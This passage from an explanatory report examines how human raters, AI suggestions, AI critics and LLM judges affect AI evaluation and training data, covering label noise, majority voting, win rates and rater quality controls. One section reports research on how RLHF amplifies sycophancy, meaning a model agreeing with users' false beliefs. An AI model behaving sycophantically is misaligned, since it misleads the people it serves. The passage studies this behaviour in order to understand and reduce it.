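AI suggestions can have a stronger effect when no answer key exists. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked crowd workers to label quotes from community conversations about Covid-19 in New York. The workers chose from 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. Some saw only the quote, while others also saw labels suggested by GPT-4, shown as plain text, shown as text that named AI as the source, or already highlighted on the form. Five people labelled each of the 200 quotes in each condition.

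The table compares workers who had GPT-4's suggestions with workers who had none. The F1 score in the last row runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a model finds most of the right labels and adds few wrong ones.

| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |
| GPT-4's labels chosen by at least three of five workers | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels chosen by all five workers | 8% | 28–38% |
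| GPT-4's F1 score, with the workers' majority labels as the answer key | 0.47 | 0.79 (plain text) |

The suggestions saved no time, although saving time is the usual reason for using them. Workers who saw them took some extra seconds, perhaps because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. These workers did feel more confident and thought they understood the task better. About 12% of answers to the basic comprehension checks were wrong, with no significant difference between the groups, so the workers who saw suggestions hadn't simply stopped reading.

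GPT-4's score rose by 0.32 although its labels stayed the same. Only the answer key had changed, because the workers who made it had seen the labels they were supposed to be checking. Llama's score rose even more, from 0.44 to 0.79, when workers saw its suggestions. A developer who tested a model this way would report a large improvement even though the model had not improved.

The suggestions also changed which motives appeared most common in the community. Workers without them found four quotes in which someone based a decision about vaccination on data, making this the rarest personal motive. Workers with GPT-4's plain-text suggestions found 19, which tied it for second most common.

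GPT-4 may sometimes have been right where the unassisted workers were wrong. The task is subjective, the workers had no special knowledge of these communities, and some of GPT-4's suggestions may have taught workers to recognise a theme. But Schroeder and colleagues also compared the models with each other. With GPT-4's labels as the answer key, Llama scored 0.62, well above its score against the unassisted workers. So the two models, though made by different companies, agreed with each other more than with people. Checking one model's labels against another's would therefore be a weak safeguard against the first model's biases.

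### AI critics

An AI critic points out possible faults in an output, and the rater still decides the rating. This should help most with the problem Wen and colleagues found, that raters didn't know which part of a program to test. If the critic flags a possible failure on an empty list, the rater can test that case, which is usually easier than searching for an unknown fault.

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI described CriticGPT, an early AI model for finding errors in computer code. They trained it partly on programs into which contractors had inserted bugs. It caught more bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review code, but it also reported some that didn't exist. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, so they contributed mainly by rejecting false criticisms. The critic also found hundreds of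 errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless. The models are now old, and current critics probably find more errors, but raters still have to recognise false criticisms.

In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong. An AI critic finds a real fault in 80 of the wrong answers and invents a fault in 90 of the 900 correct ones. A rater who believes every criticism rejects 170 answers, 90 of which are correct. A rater who checks each criticism, and dismisses two-thirds of the invented faults and a tenth of the real ones, rejects 72 wrong answers and 30 correct ones.

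Both raters must also rate the 20 wrong answers that drew no criticism. If they assume that an answer without criticism is correct, they will miss all 20, including any they would have caught on their own. A vendor could reduce this risk by having raters rate each answer before they see any criticism and again afterwards. Comparing the two ratings would also show whether the criticism improved a rater's judgement or changed it without improving it.

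### LLM judges in place of raters

An LLM judge replaces the human rater. On some tasks, it does at least as well as generalists, as in Kumar and colleagues' study of empathy. Schroeder and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli found that ChatGPT outperformed crowd workers at labelling text.

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model can replace one member of a group of raters without anyone being able to tell from the ratings. The researchers calculated Krippendorff's alpha for the human group, then recalculated it with the model in place of one person. They repeated this for each person and for many random samples of the items. The model counts as equivalent to a human rater if alpha stays within a small margin of the human group's.

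The model passed on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, but not on PolitiFact, which concerns the truth of political statements. The failure is harder to interpret than the pass. Failing to establish equivalence doesn't prove that the model differs from the group, and a model that knew more than the group could lower the group's agreement by answering correctly. Because the test measures whether a model's ratings are consistent with the group's, it suits film ratings, which have no correct answer, better than factual claims.

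*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) tested how well LLM judges could tell whether a source article supports a summary of it. Given the same instructions as the human raters, the judges matched the human label on about 70% to 74% of 7,793 summaries in several languages. Their verdicts had a correlation of at most 0.50 with the human labels, compared with 0.59 for a smaller model trained specifically on such ratings.

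Two of the judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed 89% of the time, while human raters had agreed only 73% of the time. If the judges' mistakes were unrelated, two judges this accurate would agree on about 60% of summaries, and both would be wrong on about 8%. To agree on 89%, they must both have differed from the human label on at least a fifth of the summaries. Gehrmann thinks the two models rely on similar features in the text. A developer who used one to check the other would learn little about the mistakes they share.

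LLM judges also do worse when the outputs are close in quality. Gehrmann cites a benchmark in which judges picked which of two translations people had scored higher. The judges were nearly perfect when the human scores were far apart. When the scores were close, GPT-4o was right on 61% of pairs for English to German and 80% for English to Chinese, the two ends of its range, where guessing would give 50%. A small translation-scoring model from 2022 got 86% on the close English-to-Chinese pairs, though it did much worse than GPT-4o on translations into English. GPT-4o is no longer a leading model, but its uneven results are a reason to test a judge separately on each task.

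All of these scores depend on the human labels. If two raters agree 73% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are unrelated and equally common, each is right about 84% of the time. A perfect judge would then match a single rater's label on only 84% of summaries. A judge that matched the rater's label on 74% could be right about 85% of the time, slightly more often than the raters. Gehrmann's comparison therefore can't establish that the judges were worse than the people. The specially trained model may also have scored higher partly because it learned those raters' habits.

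More accurate labels would settle the question, and they have to come from people who can do the task well without help. A developer that replaces most of its raters with an LLM judge needs far fewer human ratings, but each one matters more because the developer uses it to decide whether to trust the judge. If the remaining raters secretly consult the same model, its mistakes end up in the labels used to check the judge, and the judge's measured accuracy rises the more the raters rely on the model.

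## What more raters can and cannot average out

A vendor with thousands of lightly trained raters can give the same output to several of them and combine their ratings. If each rater is right more often than not, the combined rating is more accurate than a single person's, as long as the raters' mistakes are unrelated. This is the best argument for a large workforce with little training, because no individual rater has to be especially good.

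### Majority votes

Suppose an odd number of raters, n, each have a probability p of picking the better of two answers. The probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of n. With five raters, the majority is right if three, four or five of them are, which gives

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

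If five raters judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the probabilities that exactly three, four or five of them are right are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168. Their majority vote is therefore right 84% of the time. If each rater is right only 60% of the time, the majority of five is right 68% of the time, and it takes about 100 raters to reach 98%.

Two papers from 2008 supported the use of cheap labels. In one, *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers do five language tasks, such as identifying emotions in text, judging how similar two words are and putting events in order. On all five, the workers' labels agreed closely with those of experts. The tasks were short and needed little special knowledge, unlike checking a page of medical claims.

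The other paper, *Get Another Label?* by Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, examines when a second or third label on the same item is worth paying for. It finds that labelling every item several times can help considerably if the items cost money to prepare, though choosing which items to relabel is generally better. Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues (2010) note in *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers* that when labelling is cheap, preparing an item can cost much more than labelling it. That is rarely true of AI outputs, because a language model can write another pair of answers for very little. A developer can therefore often spend the money on rating new pairs rather than relabelling old ones.

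Individuals in Epping and colleagues' blood-cell experiment missed 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells. If their misses had been independent and every cell equally hard, a majority vote of nine people would have missed 17% to 27%. Groups of nine giving yes-or-no answers missed 28%. Voting helped less than predicted, probably because some cells misled most people.

### Mistakes that raters share

Voting makes results worse when raters are right less than half the time. If raters are each right 40% of the time, a majority vote of five is right only 32% of the time, and a majority vote of a hundred is almost always wrong. Accuracy fell below half in one of Wen and colleagues' reading experiments, where raters were wrong on 58.5% of the trained model's answers.

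The average can also hide the problem. Suppose raters are right 90% of the time on two-thirds of the items but only 30% of the time on the rest, which contain convincing false claims. Their average accuracy is 70%, the same as in the earlier example, but voting has a very different effect:

| Number of raters | Majority is right if all items are equally hard | Majority is right if a third of the items mislead most raters |
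|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 72% |
| 11 | 92% | 69% |
| 101 | Nearly 100% | 67% |

With 101 raters, the majority is right on nearly all the ordinary items and wrong on nearly all the misleading ones. One rater picked at random would do slightly better. Weighting the raters by Dawid and Skene's method doesn't reliably solve this, because it also assumes that the raters' mistakes are unrelated.

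When raters give scores instead of votes, their errors may be correlated to some degree. The variance of the average of n scores is σ²/n if the errors are unrelated, where σ² is the variance of one rater's errors. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ, the variance is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The n raters then count as only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.2, 100 raters count as 4.8. The first five already count as 2.8, so the other 95 add the equivalent of two people. However many raters the vendor adds, the total can't exceed 1/ρ, which is five.

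Choosing raters who make different mistakes helps more than adding raters who make similar ones. Ten raters whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 count as 3.6 independent raters. If five come from each of two groups, and their errors have a correlation of 0.2 within each group but are unrelated between groups, the ten count as 5.6.

Language models' errors can be even more correlated than people's. If the human labels in Gehrmann's test were right, the errors of the two LLM judges that agreed so often had a correlation of about 0.7, so together they count as about 1.2 independent judges.

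The formula for correlated errors still assumes that raters are right on average. If every rater scores confident answers half a point too high, the average of a million such scores will also be half a point too high.

### Several generalists or one specialist

Whether several generalists cost less than one specialist depends on the generalists' accuracy and pay. Mercor reports average pay of $105 an hour for its AI training jobs. At that rate, a specialist who spends five minutes on an item costs $8.75. The table shows how many generalists it would take to match a specialist who is right 90% of the time, if each generalist also spends five minutes on the item and their mistakes are unrelated. Its two pay rates come from Nova, the Meta project with reduced pay, and Mercor's advertisement for generalists.

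| Each generalist is right | Generalists needed | Cost at $16 an hour | Cost at $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 3 | $4.00 | $12.50 |
| 70% of the time | 9 | $12.00 | $37.50 |
| 60% of the time | About 40 | About $53 | About $167 |

Generalists are cheaper here only if they are already fairly accurate and earn the lower rate. The comparison favours them more in fields where experts are paid more. A dermatologist paid $250 an hour costs about $21 for five minutes, so nine generalists at the lower rate would be cheaper even if each was right only 70% of the time. These figures include only pay, not the vendor's charges.

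The generalists also have to be able to recognise the error. If one accepts a wrong dose because they don't know the right one, nine probably will too. In Freitag and colleagues' Chinese-to-English comparison, the combined scores of 70 crowd workers still ranked a machine translation system first, while those of six professionals did not.

If a workforce grows by hiring less accurate people, and the average rater's chance of being right falls from 0.7 to 0.6, a vendor that used five raters per item would need about 23 to keep the majority right 84% of the time.

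### Win rates

Developers often compare two models by their win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters prefer one model's answer to the other's. Suppose model A's answer is better in a share p of comparisons, and each rating has a probability e of being the wrong way round. Raters choose A when it is better and they are right, or when it is worse and they are wrong, so the observed win rate is

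p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = 0.5 + (p − 0.5)(1 − 2e)

Random errors pull every win rate towards 50%. A true win rate of 60% appears as 56% when the error rate e is 0.2, and as 54% when e is 0.3. These error rates are realistic for crowd workers. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) cites research that found errors in 19% to 37% of the preferences studied.

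The developer then needs more comparisons to tell A's lead from a tie. The last column shows how many make the usual 95% margin of error as small as the lead:

| Error rate (e) | Observed win rate if the true rate is 60% | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | About 100 |
| 0.2 | 56% | About 270 |
| 0.3 | 54% | About 600 |
| 0.4 | 52% | About 2,400 |

A large, cheap workforce can supply those comparisons. Random errors don't change which model is ahead, and a developer that has measured e on gold items can use the formula to recover the true win rate.

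Rating more comparisons once is also usually better than rating fewer comparisons several times. At an error rate of e = 0.3, single ratings of 1,000 comparisons measure a close contest about as precisely as 160 error-free ratings. Having five raters vote on each of 200 comparisons takes the same number of ratings but is only as precise as about 90 error-free ones. Voting reduces errors, but not by enough to make up for the smaller number of comparisons.

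Real raters don't make errors at a fixed rate. The contractors who rated InstructGPT's training comparisons agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If random errors caused all their disagreement, each would be wrong about 16% of the time, and no observed win rate could go much above 84%. But contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time. InstructGPT could have been better on practically every prompt, but it is much more likely that raters made fewer errors when the two answers clearly differed.

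Errors that favour one model are more serious because they can change the winner. Suppose A is better in only 45% of comparisons, but its answers sound more confident. When A is better, raters choose it 95% of the time. When B is better, they still choose A 40% of the time. A's observed win rate is

0.45 × 0.95 + 0.55 × 0.40 ≈ 65%

A appears well ahead when it is actually behind. More ratings from the same workforce would narrow the margin of error around 65% and make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

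### Random errors in training data

A reward model learns from many raters' choices, so it averages their errors even if only one person rates each pair. Suppose careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time. Under the formula that links scores to choices, the reward model should score A about 2.2 points higher. If 20% of the ratings are reversed, raters prefer A only 74% of the time and the gap shrinks to about 1.0, but the reward model still ranks A first.

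In 2024, Gao and colleagues tested how much labelling errors matter. They trained a large reward model on human preferences and treated its choices as correct. They had a smaller language model write pairs of answers, labelled the pairs with the reward model's choices, and added errors at rates from 5% to 50%. They then trained the smaller model on these labels with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model.

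The score was the trained model's win rate against the same model before DPO. At error rates below 30%, raising the error rate by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly when 45% of the labels were wrong, but made the model worse at 50%. The models were small even for 2024, and a reward model determined both the correct labels and the final score, so the shape of the curve is more informative than the exact numbers.

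Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, flipped labels in a widely used set of about 161,000 human comparisons of chatbot answers, then trained reward models on them. Flipping 10% at random lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive. For a model with 86 million parameters, the gap halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and for one with 2 billion, it halved at about 33%. Wu cites *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) for a similar result, that reward models tolerate random flips when less than 30% to 40% of labels are flipped.

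Wu interprets the shrinking gap as damage that ordinary accuracy checks miss. But the formula predicts part of this shrinkage, since a model trained on less reliable labels should be less confident. The smaller reward model lost confidence in this way. As more labels were flipped, it made fewer confident correct predictions, but the number of confident wrong ones did not increase.

The stronger evidence of harm comes from a test in which the reward models picked the best of up to 64 answers to a prompt. The more labels had been flipped in a model's training data, the less its chosen answers improved on randomly picked ones, and at 50% they were no better. But every reward model, including the one trained on 50% flips, gave its chosen answers higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who looked only at those scores would think the selection was working.

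The unflipped labels in Wu's experiment also contained errors. When Wu had 50 people from Prolific judge some of the same comparisons, they agreed with the existing labels only 56.1% of the time. The 10% of flips therefore added to an unknown number of existing errors, so the true error rate in each condition was probably higher than the stated one.

### Errors that a reward model learns

Random errors matter less as the number of ratings grows, because correct ratings still outnumber wrong ones for each kind of pair. A shared error makes wrong ratings the majority for some pairs, so the reward model learns the error as a preference. If 60% of raters prefer a confident false answer to a cautious true one, the reward model will score the false answer about 0.4 points higher. Another million ratings would make the estimate of that gap more precise without correcting the error.

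This difference may explain an apparent conflict between the two experiments. Gao and colleagues tried three kinds of error, including one that was more common when the answers were close in quality, and found no significant difference in how much harm they did. But in Wu's experiment, flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed what the reward model learned, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact.

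In all three of Gao and colleagues' conditions, a pair's label was more likely to be right than wrong until the error rate reached 50%, so averaging over more raters would correct these errors. It would not correct the errors in Wu's study, where every targeted pair had the wrong label.

Flipping close pairs surprisingly did more harm than flipping clear ones, even though flipped clear pairs should contradict the rest of the data more sharply. Wu argues that close pairs have a disproportionate effect on what a reward model learns. Real raters would rarely get every close pair wrong, so the experiment shows how much damage concentrated errors could do rather than how much they usually do.

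Correction methods also work better on random errors. One version of DPO, described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), assumes that every label has the same probability ε of being wrong. DPO normally trains by reducing a loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits the labels. The corrected loss is

((1 − ε) × loss with the label as given − ε × loss with the label reversed) / (1 − 2ε)

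The denominator contains 1 − 2ε, the same factor that shrinks a win rate. This factor reaches zero when half the labels are wrong, at which point nothing can be learned from them. The guide suggests that ε is between 0.05 and 0.2 for most real ratings, which is lower than most of the range that Gao and colleagues cite for crowd workers.

The correction can't identify which labels are wrong, so it fails if raters make more errors on some kinds of answer than on others. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared flipping labels at random with flipping them based on the length of the answers. Once 20% of the labels were flipped based on length, a different method for handling label errors did worse than plain DPO. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also made the chance of a flip depend on the item, and found that plain DPO lost accuracy faster than methods designed for label errors. Each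 paper introduced its own method and reported that it performed best.

Some shared errors are harmless because training depends on comparisons. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) systematically shifted the ratings along their scale before training a reward model. The model's accuracy on a standard test stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% without the shift. If every rater is equally generous to both answers, the better one still scores higher. The crowd workers in the translation study, however, raised the scores of bad translations much more than those of good ones.

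Shared errors can also come from sources other than the raters. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a popular set of preference data. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples, and people found the bug only by inspecting the data months after its release.

Raters might not notice such a bug either. In another part of Wu's study, the 50 participants chose between two chatbot answers and then explained their choice, but in 200 cases the page showed them the answer they had rejected. They did not object in 91% of these cases, and many explained why the rejected answer was better. The page showed only one answer, so people who could see both would probably catch more swaps.

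### How training amplifies a shared error

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how a small shared preference can have a large effect on a model. They study sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. Raters seem to reward agreement. In an analysis of existing preference data cited in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), answers that matched the user's views were more likely to be preferred.

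In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(β × reward), then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. β measures how strongly training favours high rewards. Sycophancy increases if answers that agree with the user have a higher average value of exp(β × reward) than answers that correct the user.

Suppose a model agrees with a false claim in 20% of its answers before training, and raters' preferences give every agreeing answer a reward 0.4 points higher than every correcting one. The table shows the result:

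| Strength of training (β) | Share of answers that agree with the false claim |
|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 3 | 46% |
| 5 | 65% |

Raters preferred the answer that agreed with a false claim by only 60% to 40%. Stronger training on that same preference produced a model that agrees with the claim most of the time.

The effect is small if the model almost never agreed with the claim before training, because training then has few agreeing answers to make more common. Real rewards also vary among agreeing answers and among correcting ones, so under strong training a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can increase sycophancy even if correcting answers have the higher average reward. Shapira and colleagues found in computational experiments that reward gaps were common and changed the model's behaviour in every set-up they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty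 from the reward of agreeing answers, but a developer can do this only for a bias it already knows about.

### More ratings or better ones

The most direct test of a growing pool of raters comes from robotics. In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on people's comparisons of short clips of simulated robots moving. They varied the number of raters from 10 to 25, 50 and 100 while keeping the total number of comparisons the same, then used each reward model to train the robots. The robots performed worse as the number of raters grew, except with the researchers' own method, which combines several specialised scoring components.

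The experiment can't show whether the raters made more mistakes or just had different ideas of good movement, such as speed or stability. It also didn't directly test chatbots or the effect of training, since the larger pools weren't less trained. But it shows that spreading the same number of ratings over more people can make a reward model worse if the model has to learn a single standard from those ratings.

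A model trained on many people's ratings can also be more consistent than the people. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), Afzali, Jeon and Brbić trained a small language model on 30% of a set of human preferences and had it label the rest. A larger model trained on only the small model's most confident labels did better than one trained on the human labels. The small model may have averaged out some random errors, and keeping only its confident labels would have removed many close calls. But they ran each experiment only once. They also scored the results with another reward model, so the scores wouldn't reveal any biases that model shared with the raters.

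More data doesn't necessarily help if nobody checks it. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) examined five public sets of preference data in which language models had supplied many of the labels. In four of the sets, a separate reward model agreed with only 70% to 80% of the labels, though the reward model may have been wrong in some of the disagreements. A filtered combination of the five sets gave better results than the best original set, despite being 30% smaller.

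*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that adding 12 million unchecked preference pairs did not improve on a reward model trained on a small, carefully selected set. Those pairs had no original human labels, so the result is only indirect evidence about hiring more raters.

A smaller experiment in the same paper is more relevant because it changed how people rated. The same annotators checked three similar batches of data under different conditions. The reward model's average score before they started was 71.0.

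| What annotators had | Reward model's score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for judging it | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a strict checking procedure | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before the annotators' work, reward models trained on the three batches had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 could be chance, but the gain of 3.2 is too large for that. Under the full procedure, annotators had to check facts with a search engine and have an AI run any code. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the AI assistants, and checking each pair probably took longer. The experiment suggests that a developer with a fixed budget may do better to pay the same people to check fewer answers properly than to collect more quick ratings.

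## Keeping ratings reliable as the workforce grows

Adding raters doesn't correct mistakes they all make, so a growing vendor also has to control who rates, what they learn and how carefully they work. New raters usually take a test, learn the rules and practise against expert ratings, and the vendor then checks their work in several ways. Vendors publish little about these controls, and most documented cases come from research projects with far fewer raters, where an expert still had time to look at individual mistakes.

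### Qualification tests

A qualification test keeps out people who can't do the task or won't read the instructions. *SafeTutors* (2026), which measures how safely AI tutors behave, tested crowd workers on ten conversations between a student and a tutor. Workers had to confirm or reject a risk category for each conversation. They needed at least eight correct answers to pass, and 24 of the 33 workers did.

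A short test like this stops nearly everyone who guesses, but it can't rank the rest reliably:

| True accuracy | Chance of getting at least 8 of 10 right |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 5% |
| 70% | 38% |
| 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 93% |

Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, were much stricter. They screened 200 Mechanical Turk workers to judge summaries, and each needed more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99% to enter the screening. After some training, the workers judged three summaries on six yes-or-no questions, such as whether everything in the summary appeared in the article. One page also included an instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers, which 62 people missed. Only 26 passed with no more than one mistake.

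Those 26 could then take an endurance test, which involved scoring 40 summaries over about an hour. Seven never started it and seven stopped partway, which left 12 people, or 6% of the original group. The endurance test therefore selected for stamina and availability more than skill.

On a later task, the screened workers agreed with one another far more than 276 unscreened workers did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53 compared with 0.08. But when Zhang and colleagues compared a sample of the screened workers' scores with experts' scores, the correlation was 0.03, with a 95% range from −0.61 to 0.65. It is therefore still unknown whether the screening found workers who rate accurately.

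The screening cost $43 for each worker who qualified, partly because the first test paid only about $2 an hour. If every test had paid $15 an hour, it would have cost about $210. At that wage, a vendor that wanted 10,000 such raters would have to test about 167,000 people and spend about $2 million, so a fast-growing vendor will be tempted to lower the pass mark.

Some tests resemble the job more closely. *Xpertbench* (2026), which evaluates AI models on professional tasks, gave its experts an exam in their own field and then a trial task with the same instructions as the real work. The trial can identify people who know their field but don't follow the instructions.

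Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes four tests for candidates to produce its training data, including a 50-minute language test. In another, candidates graded and ranked answers, and had to match the preferences of Meta's own team on more than 26 of 31 questions. This selects raters who share the team's preferences, which is reasonable if the team wants its own standards applied, but it also favors candidates who overlook the same things the team does.

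### Training and calibration

After the test, raters learn the rules and compare their ratings with those of experts. One of the best-documented examples is POLLUX, a benchmark for AI-written Russian text. For each scoring criterion, panels of experts collected clearly good texts, clearly bad ones and difficult cases, and added short notes on how to reason about the difficult ones (Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues, 2025, *Eye of Judgement*).

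Candidates then took an exam and needed a match of 0.7 with the reference answers. When a candidate's score differed from the reference, a supervisor read the candidate's comments to judge how serious the difference was. Comments can show whether someone overlooked an error or had a defensible reason for the score. But everyone who worked on POLLUX had to pass the exam, so the project's results can't show how much the training and exam improved accuracy.

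In *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), a study of how people and models explain their answers, two of the researchers marked the annotators' training work and returned it so the annotators could learn from their mistakes. This resembles frame-of-reference training, which has strong evidence behind it for employee ratings. The project had only seven annotators, paid £22.59 an hour. If marking one person's work takes half an hour, marking the work of all seven would take 3.5 hours, compared with 1,000 hours for a workforce of 2,000.

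Raters for *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, practised on 100 items with established answers before they started rating. Newcomers to a related project, *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (2025), trained for four weeks, though they wrote prompts and answers instead of rating them. Four weeks of training would leave only two weeks for work on a six-week contract of the kind Lambert describes.

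Calibration can't supply missing knowledge of a field, and it teaches any mistakes in the reference ratings to everyone.

### Hidden gold items

A rater who passes an exam may stop trying afterwards. Hidden gold items, which have known correct answers, can catch this because the rater doesn't know which items are checks. *MultiProSE* (2025), which labelled propaganda and emotion in Arabic texts, used about 400 gold items, or 5% of its collection. Two specialists in Arabic reviewed the answer key. The project told annotators about their mistakes on gold items and discarded all the labels of anyone whose reliability score fell below 70%.

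When about 5% of tasks are gold items, measuring a new rater's accuracy takes a long time. A rater who does 40 tasks a day completes two gold items a day and needs 25 working days to complete 50. Even then, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points for a rater who scores 80%. If a fifth of the gold items are harmful, the rater will have seen only ten harmful ones.

Short contracts can therefore end before anyone knows how accurate the rater is. The table assumes that everyone stays for the same length of time, does the same amount of work, and has a replacement as soon as they leave:

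| Length of stay | Share of ratings from people with fewer than 50 gold items |
|---|---|
| 5 weeks | 100% |
| 10 weeks | 50% |
| 6 months | 19% |
| 1 year | 10% |

Growth makes this worse. If a workforce triples within five weeks, up to two-thirds of its raters will have completed fewer than 50 gold items, even if nobody leaves.

A vendor can score newcomers sooner by giving them more gold items at the start. If a quarter of the tasks in the first week are gold items, a rater completes 50 of them in five days, and the vendor can then reduce the share. The vendor loses a quarter of each newcomer's output for that week, but it can hold back their other ratings until it has their score.

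Large workforces also use up gold items faster. If 10,000 raters each do two a day, each item in a set of 400 appears an average of 50 times daily, and raters who compare notes in a group chat could soon recognise the items. Experts then have to write new ones, as they do whenever a new model starts making different mistakes.

### Detecting careless raters by their behaviour

Comparing workers' scores and checking how long they spend on each task can help identify careless raters without an answer key. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, one worker who had passed the qualification test agreed poorly with the others. According to activity records, the worker scored most articles in less time than it takes to read them at 130 words a minute. Because 130 words a minute is slow for silent reading, the timing alone would have been weak evidence, but together with the low agreement it suggests carelessness.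 Removing the worker raised the group's alpha from 0.40 to 0.45.

Speed was less useful for filtering a large group of unscreened workers. When Zhang and colleagues kept only workers who had spent enough time and done at least three tasks, agreement barely changed. Spending a long time on a task doesn't show that a worker was careful, since a careless worker can leave the page open.

*Help Me Write a Story* used raters' behaviour only to decide whose work to inspect. After each batch of work from raters who had passed the initial quiz, the researchers checked each person's agreement with others, median time per story and variation in time. They then graded by hand the work of anyone whose results were unusual. Other people had to redo about 360 responses, or about 6% of the total, which took only about eight hours at the median pace of 82 seconds. These checks would still miss a rater who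 made common mistakes while working at a normal speed.

Chatbot users write their own prompts and so can't receive gold items. Cai and Li's way of estimating their attentiveness relies on one of the two models being stronger. If attentive people prefer the stronger model's answer with probability μ, and η is a user's attentiveness from 0 to 1, the user picks the stronger model with probability

0.5 + η × (μ − 0.5)

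Suppose μ is 0.74. Over 50 comparisons, a highly attentive user (η = 0.98) would choose the stronger model about 37 times, and a mostly careless one (η = 0.2) about 27 times. The method estimates how attentiveness varies across users, then uses each person's choices to estimate how attentive that person is. If the models are equally good, every user would choose each model about 25 times, and the method can't distinguish attentive users from careless ones.

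Cai and Li tested this with 400 simulated users who made 50 comparisons each. They trained a language model on the data with and without the least attentive fifth of users. Removing those users raised the trained model's win rate against its untrained version by one to six percentage points, but made no difference when both answers came from the same model.

The simulated users either paid attention or guessed at random, but real people have habits. Someone who always picks the longer answer would look attentive if the stronger model wrote longer answers, and someone with a good reason to prefer the weaker model would look careless.

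### Duplicate ratings

Giving the same item to two raters and sending disagreements to a third person catches many individual mistakes. *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (2025), a project that marked personal details such as card numbers in text, did this for the items in its answer key. Work went to arbitration if the two raters' versions matched by less than 85%.

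Suppose two raters are each right on 80% of yes-or-no items, and an expert arbiter is right on 95%:

| | Raters' mistakes are unrelated | Raters share many mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong, so nobody notices | 4% | 12% |
| Disagreements sent to the arbiter | 32% | 16% |
| Final error rate | 5.6% | 12.8% |

Shared mistakes make the system look better while making it work worse, because fewer items reach the arbiter.

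The main drawback of collecting several ratings for each judgement is the expense. Martynov and colleagues collected an average of 2.9 per judgement in POLLUX, which took 24,447 hours and cost $262,316. Single ratings would have cost roughly $90,000. They wanted more overlap on the specialised criteria but had only enough experts for two ratings each. In about 9.6% of all cases, there were only two experts and they disagreed. Removing those cases left the ranking of the AI models unchanged, so the project could have ranked the models without resolving every disagreement.

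### Review by senior raters

If senior raters know more than ordinary raters, they can catch mistakes that two ordinary raters both make. But they rarely have time to check everything. The personal-data project reviewed only 10% to 15% of its production work because of the time and cost.

Checking a sample of ratings hardly improves the data directly. If raters are wrong on 20% of items, and reviewers check 10% of the work and correct 70% of the errors they see, the error rate falls only to 18.6%. The sample is more useful for finding which raters or rules are causing errors. In *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus*, experienced reviewers with doctorates checked every item, which is harder to afford as the volume grows.

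The success of feedback and selection depends on the reviewers' own ability. *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (2021) randomly assigned crowd workers to different ways of writing multiple-choice questions. Training, followed by repeated feedback and selection based on experts' judgements, produced more challenging questions. On questions whose answers people agreed on unanimously, the gap between human and model performance was on average twice as large as under the basic method. The process wasn't effective when the feedback and selection were based on other crowd workers' judgements.

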